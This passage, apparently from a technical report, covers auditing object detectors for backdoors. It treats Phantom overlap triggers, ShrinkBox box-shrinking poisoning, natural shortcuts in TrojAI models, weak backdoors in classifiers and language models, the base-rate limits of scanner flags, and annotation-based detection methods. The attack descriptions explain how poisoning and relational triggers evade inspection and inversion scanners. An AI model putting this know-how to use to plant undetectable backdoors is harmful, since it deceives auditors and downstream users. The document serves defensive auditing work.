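Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, list several ways a backdoor can get into a model besides data poisoning. For example, an attacker can tamper with the model itself, or backdoor a model that other developers later use as a starting point. Reese and colleagues add that a backdoor can come through insiders or the cloud platforms on which companies build their models. They also warn of typosquatting, where an attacker publishes a dataset under a name that developers easily mistake for a trusted one.

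| Origin of the backdoor | What the training set would show |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Altered annotations on images with the trigger |
| A backdoored starting model | Nothing, if the later data is clean |
| A changed training process | Sometimes nothing |
| Edited weights or network structure | Nothing |
| An owner's watermark | Depends on the method; for the box watermark, slightly enlarged boxes around one type of object |
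| A shortcut learned from ordinary data | Correct annotations, but a feature that usually appears with one class |

If the auditor knows the trigger and has the training set, the most direct check is to search the images for the trigger and look at the boxes around it. The auditor can also train a new detector on the same data, with trusted code and a trusted starting model. If the new detector responds to the trigger, the cause is in the data. If it doesn't, the backdoor may have come from somewhere else, the new detector may have learned the poison too weakly, or the supplier may have handed over a cleaned copy of the dataset.

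### Triggers made of ordinary objects

*Phantom* shows that inspecting a training set may reveal little about an attack, because the trigger is an overlap between two ordinary objects. The attacker adds a loss term that makes the detector most confident about the trigger object, less confident about the victim and least confident about the target class. In most versions, the attacker also adds false boxes next to the victim, one in the misclassification and moved-box attacks and two in the false-object attack.

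The disappearance attack leaves the victim object's correct box and class in place, and the detector learns to suppress the object only through an extra loss term. The attack worked in 82% to 88% of cases on COCO and 95% to 97% on PASCAL VOC, across four versions of YOLO. Someone checking the annotations would find nothing wrong with them, and a new detector trained on the same data with ordinary code would probably not have the backdoor.

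A scan of the finished model could easily miss an overlap trigger too, because there is no patch to paste on or reconstruct. In one outdoor demonstration, the detector labelled a person as a pizza once the person's box overlapped a car's box enough. An auditor looking for such a trigger among COCO's classes would have to test 6,320 pairs of trigger and victim classes. Each pair also needs a control, since an object partly hidden behind anything is harder to detect. For example, the auditor could compare how often the detector misses people who overlap cars with how often it misses people who overlap other things.

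Even the right pair might not activate the backdoor, because the attack is highly sensitive to the trigger object's size and position. *CIS-BA*, whose trigger is also a relation between objects, evaded the inversion method Django. A search for patches that finds nothing is therefore almost no evidence against triggers of this kind.

### Shortcuts in ordinary data

Some models behave as if they had a backdoor although nobody attacked them. Reese and colleagues looked for these "natural Trojans" in TrojAI. For each round, they took each team's best scanner and picked out the clean models that at least half of these scanners had misjudged. Over the first 12 rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and no more than 3% in the other three. In Round 10, which covered object detection, they found 8 among 72 clean models.

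These models are only candidates, because Reese and colleagues did not confirm that any of them contained an exploitable shortcut. They compared the candidates' settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In some rounds, the candidates had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately disturbed inputs. In Round 5, half of the 36 candidates were trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 available datasets. That dataset may create shortcuts, or the scanners may work poorly on models trained on it.

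In a more direct test, Reese and colleagues used the traffic-sign models from Round 11. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in a corner of the image, to make each model give the wrong class. Large patches fooled clean and backdoored models alike. With small patches on the sign, which most resembled the planted triggers, only the backdoored models had a long tail of patches with very high success rates. For many of the patches in this tail, the optimisation had recovered the planted backdoor. Where the attacker had targeted the same type of sign, 73% of the patches in the tail produced the attacker's chosen class.

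Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses exist but are less severe than planted triggers, which almost always worked. This finding helps an auditor if a small patch works nearly every time, but not if it works 60% of the time.

They also looked for shortcuts in a model that classifies buildings and other facilities in satellite images. Such a model might learn to associate football pitches with schools, and then mistake a military base with a pitch for a school. To find features that affect the error rate, they calculated

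S = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p is the error rate on n images with a feature, p′ is the rate on n′ images of the same class without it, and p\* is the rate on both sets combined. If the model misclassifies 25% of 1,000 images with the feature and 35% of 9,000 without it, S is about −6.3. A value beyond about 2 in either direction would rarely occur by chance in a single test.

For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with all the others gave an S of −14.3. This was the most extreme score from many time windows, but a value this large is hard to explain by that selection alone. The score doesn't prove that the hour itself affects the model, because images taken at different hours may also show different parts of the world. It also depends on the number of images, so a large value can come from a small difference in error rate.

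Natural shortcuts come from the training data, so retraining on the same data would probably reproduce them. The auditor has to check whether the annotations are correct, and even wrong annotations don't prove an attack. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) attributes many box errors to tired annotators and ties them to the person who drew the box, not to the image. If one person drew tight boxes on all the footage from one test car, and that car's bonnet is visible in every frame, a detector could learn to draw smaller boxes whenever it sees the bonnet. The result would look a lot like ShrinkBox, but records of who annotated which image would help to tell the two apart.

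### Poison that the model barely learned

With 1% of the eligible cars poisoned, ShrinkBox succeeded on 87% of matched cars with YOLOv10m but only about 31% with YOLOv10n. Both detectors were trained on equally poisoned datasets, so an auditor could reach opposite conclusions about the same data depending on which detector the supplier sent.

An auditor who knows the trigger can still detect a weak effect by averaging, as with the watermark. If the trigger shortens 31% of the boxes by a fifth and leaves the rest unchanged, the average height falls by about 6%. Over Shahzad and colleagues' 1,701 validation cars, random variation in that average would be only about 0.3%, assuming that individual box heights vary by 5%.

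A weak backdoor can be much harder to find than a strong one when the trigger isn't available. ODSCAN, for example, requires a reconstructed trigger that works at least 60% of the time. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's scanners on language models whose backdoors were too weak to qualify for the official tests. On a question-answering task, the scanners did almost as well as on strong backdoors, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. On 12 large language models, four scanners that had scored perfectly on strong backdoors did worse, in one case little better than guessing.

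In a study published in August 2026, Riaz and Yu weakened backdoors in image classifiers and tested four detection methods, including Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor. All four detected the strong backdoors and missed the weakened ones. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who keeps a copy of the model and can privately try many images until one works, whereas an auditor needs an effect consistent enough to stand out from ordinary errors.

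Neither group tested object detectors. Riaz and Yu's attacker also controls the training, whereas YOLOv10n learned little from a small amount of poison. The question-answering result shows that a backdoor with a low success rate can still be detected in some cases. But a clean verdict is weaker evidence about the training data than about the model. An attacker who poisons a public dataset may fail with one developer's small detector and succeed with another's larger one.

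### What a flag is worth

As with checks on single images, even a fairly accurate scanner of models raises mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. In its developers' test, ODSCAN flagged 95.35% of backdoored models and 5.88% of clean ones. The table shows what those rates would mean for 10,000 models:

| | 1% backdoored | 50% backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 95 | 4,768 |
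| Clean models flagged | 582 | 294 |
| Share of flagged models that are backdoored | 14% | 94% |
| Share of unflagged models that are backdoored | 0.05% | 4.7% |

In both cases, a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 95.35/5.88, or about 16. When 1% of models are backdoored, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 16:99, or a probability of 14%. Competitions such as TrojAI's Round 10 use collections in which about half the models are backdoored, so their results resemble the right-hand column. Nobody seems to know what share of the detectors companies download are backdoored, but it is presumably much closer to 1% than to 50%.

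If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, the 14% would rise to about 73%, assuming the two scanners' mistakes were independent. They probably aren't entirely independent, since at least half of the teams in Round 10 wrongly flagged each of eight clean detectors.

A verdict on the model is even weaker evidence about its training data than about the model itself. Suppose 10% of models come from poisoned datasets, but the poison produces a working backdoor in only half of those models. If the scanner passes the models where the poison failed as often as it passes clean ones, a pass lowers the probability that the data is poisoned only from 10% to about 5.5%. If the poison always worked, a pass would lower it to about 0.5%.

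### Can inspection find a shrunken box?

An auditor who has the training set doesn't need to infer from the model whether the set is poisoned. Shahzad and colleagues argue that inspecting the data is unlikely to help against ShrinkBox, but their evidence is a set of example pictures, including the one where a box has lost 34% of its area. They report no test with human inspectors or with software that looks for annotation errors.

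The picture also leaves out the trigger, which Shahzad and colleagues assumed to be invisible for that illustration. In the experiments, every poisoned car had a conspicuous Poké Ball on it, and there were 148 of these cars at the lowest poisoning ratio. If each was in a different image, an inspector who checked 150 of the 6,699 training images at random would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one. So the claim is plausible for the boxes but not for the dataset as a whole. An attacker could choose a less obvious trigger, but Shahzad and colleagues didn't test whether the attack would still work.

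Wrong boxes alone are weak evidence of poisoning because ordinary datasets contain many of them. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four standard datasets and compared the results with the original boxes. The stricter count below includes only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the annotators largely agreed on.

| Dataset | Misaligned boxes, all objects | Misaligned boxes, stricter count |
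|---|---|---|
| COCO | 21.0% | 9.5% |
| KITTI | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| Cityscapes | 3.8% | 2.1% |

At a poisoning ratio of 4%, ShrinkBox alters 1.7% of the boxes in its KITTI training set. Even on the stricter count, ordinary misaligned boxes are about three times as common as the altered ones.

Software for finding annotation errors usually compares a detector's predictions with the annotations. The same re-annotation project tested several methods on real errors. On KITTI, they did as follows:

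| Method | Reports that were real errors | Real errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Check every prediction without a matching annotation | 2% | 100% |
| Rank those predictions by confidence | 57% | 62% |
| ObjectLab | 41% | 34% |
| MetaDetect | 51% | 16% |
| Loss inspection | 21% | 25% |

Nearly three quarters of these errors were missing boxes, so the figures are weak evidence about boxes of the wrong size. The simple ranking did best, but it would leave most of ShrinkBox's poisoned cars off its list. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, a normal box around a poisoned car matches the shrunken annotation unless the car is very close.

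In an earlier study of pedestrians in KITTI, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) used that threshold, counting a box as misfitting only if its IoU with the new annotation was below 0.5. They found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that the automatic methods missed up to 66% of the errors. By their definition, most of ShrinkBox's boxes would not be errors.

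### Comparing boxes with held-out predictions

A search for ShrinkBox should measure size directly. The auditor could do this as follows:

1. Split the training images into five parts.
2. Train a detector on four parts and run it on the fifth. Repeat this until every image has predictions from a detector that didn't train on it.
3. For each car, divide the height of the annotated box by the height of the predicted box.
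4. Collect the cars with unusually low ratios and look for something they share.

Suppose the ratio for clean cars averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and all 592 poisoned cars at the 4% poisoning ratio are 20 metres away, with annotated boxes at 80% of the proper height. A cut-off of 0.85 would then flag about 430 poisoned cars and about 430 of the 14,208 clean ones. About half of the flagged cars would carry a Poké Ball, compared with 4% of all eligible cars.

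This assumes that the detectors draw normal boxes around poisoned cars. But the other four parts contain poison too, so the detectors may learn the backdoor and draw boxes that match the shrunken annotations. If they did so for 90% of the poisoned cars, only about 12% of the flagged cars would have a Poké Ball. That is still three times the normal share, but much easier to overlook if the trigger is subtle.

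The auditor could reduce this problem by using a small detector, since YOLOv10n learned much less from 1% poison than YOLOv10m did. Another option is to split the images by annotator or supplier instead of at random, so that if one source is poisoned, the detectors trained on the others are clean. The safest option is to use a detector trained on independent data. No one seems to have published a test of any of these options against ShrinkBox.

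People can then redraw the suspicious boxes. In the pedestrian study, drawing a box took about 44 seconds on average. At that speed, redrawing the roughly 860 flagged cars would take about 11 hours, and redrawing all 14,800 eligible cars would take about 180 hours. Even the full check would be practical for a safety-critical system.

The previous section's comparison with measured distances also works on KITTI's annotated boxes and requires no training. With the same 4.2-metre alarm, it would flag about 380 of the 592 poisoned cars and about 320 clean ones. An attacker could also alter the recorded distances, but the altered values would then disagree with the raw lidar measurements.

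*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, 2025) describes another approach, which is to insert errors into a dataset's annotations and then train a model to find them. An auditor could insert boxes shrunk by ShrinkBox's formula. In the 2026 re-annotation project, methods that did well on artificial errors often did poorly on real ones, but this matters less here because the poison is also artificial.

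Other methods look for poisoned examples without comparing boxes. *AutoDetect* (2025) proposes one for military object detection that uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and rebuild it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes methods that look for examples with an unusually low loss early in training, because models often learn a trigger quickly. One of these methods, Anti-Backdoor Learning, isolates such examples and then trains the model to forget them.

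Loss inspection flags boxes with a high loss, because a wrong annotation conflicts with what the detector has learned. A shrunken box could have a high loss until the detector learns the backdoor, and a low loss afterwards. An auditor who checks the loss only once could therefore miss it, and would do better to record each box's loss throughout training.
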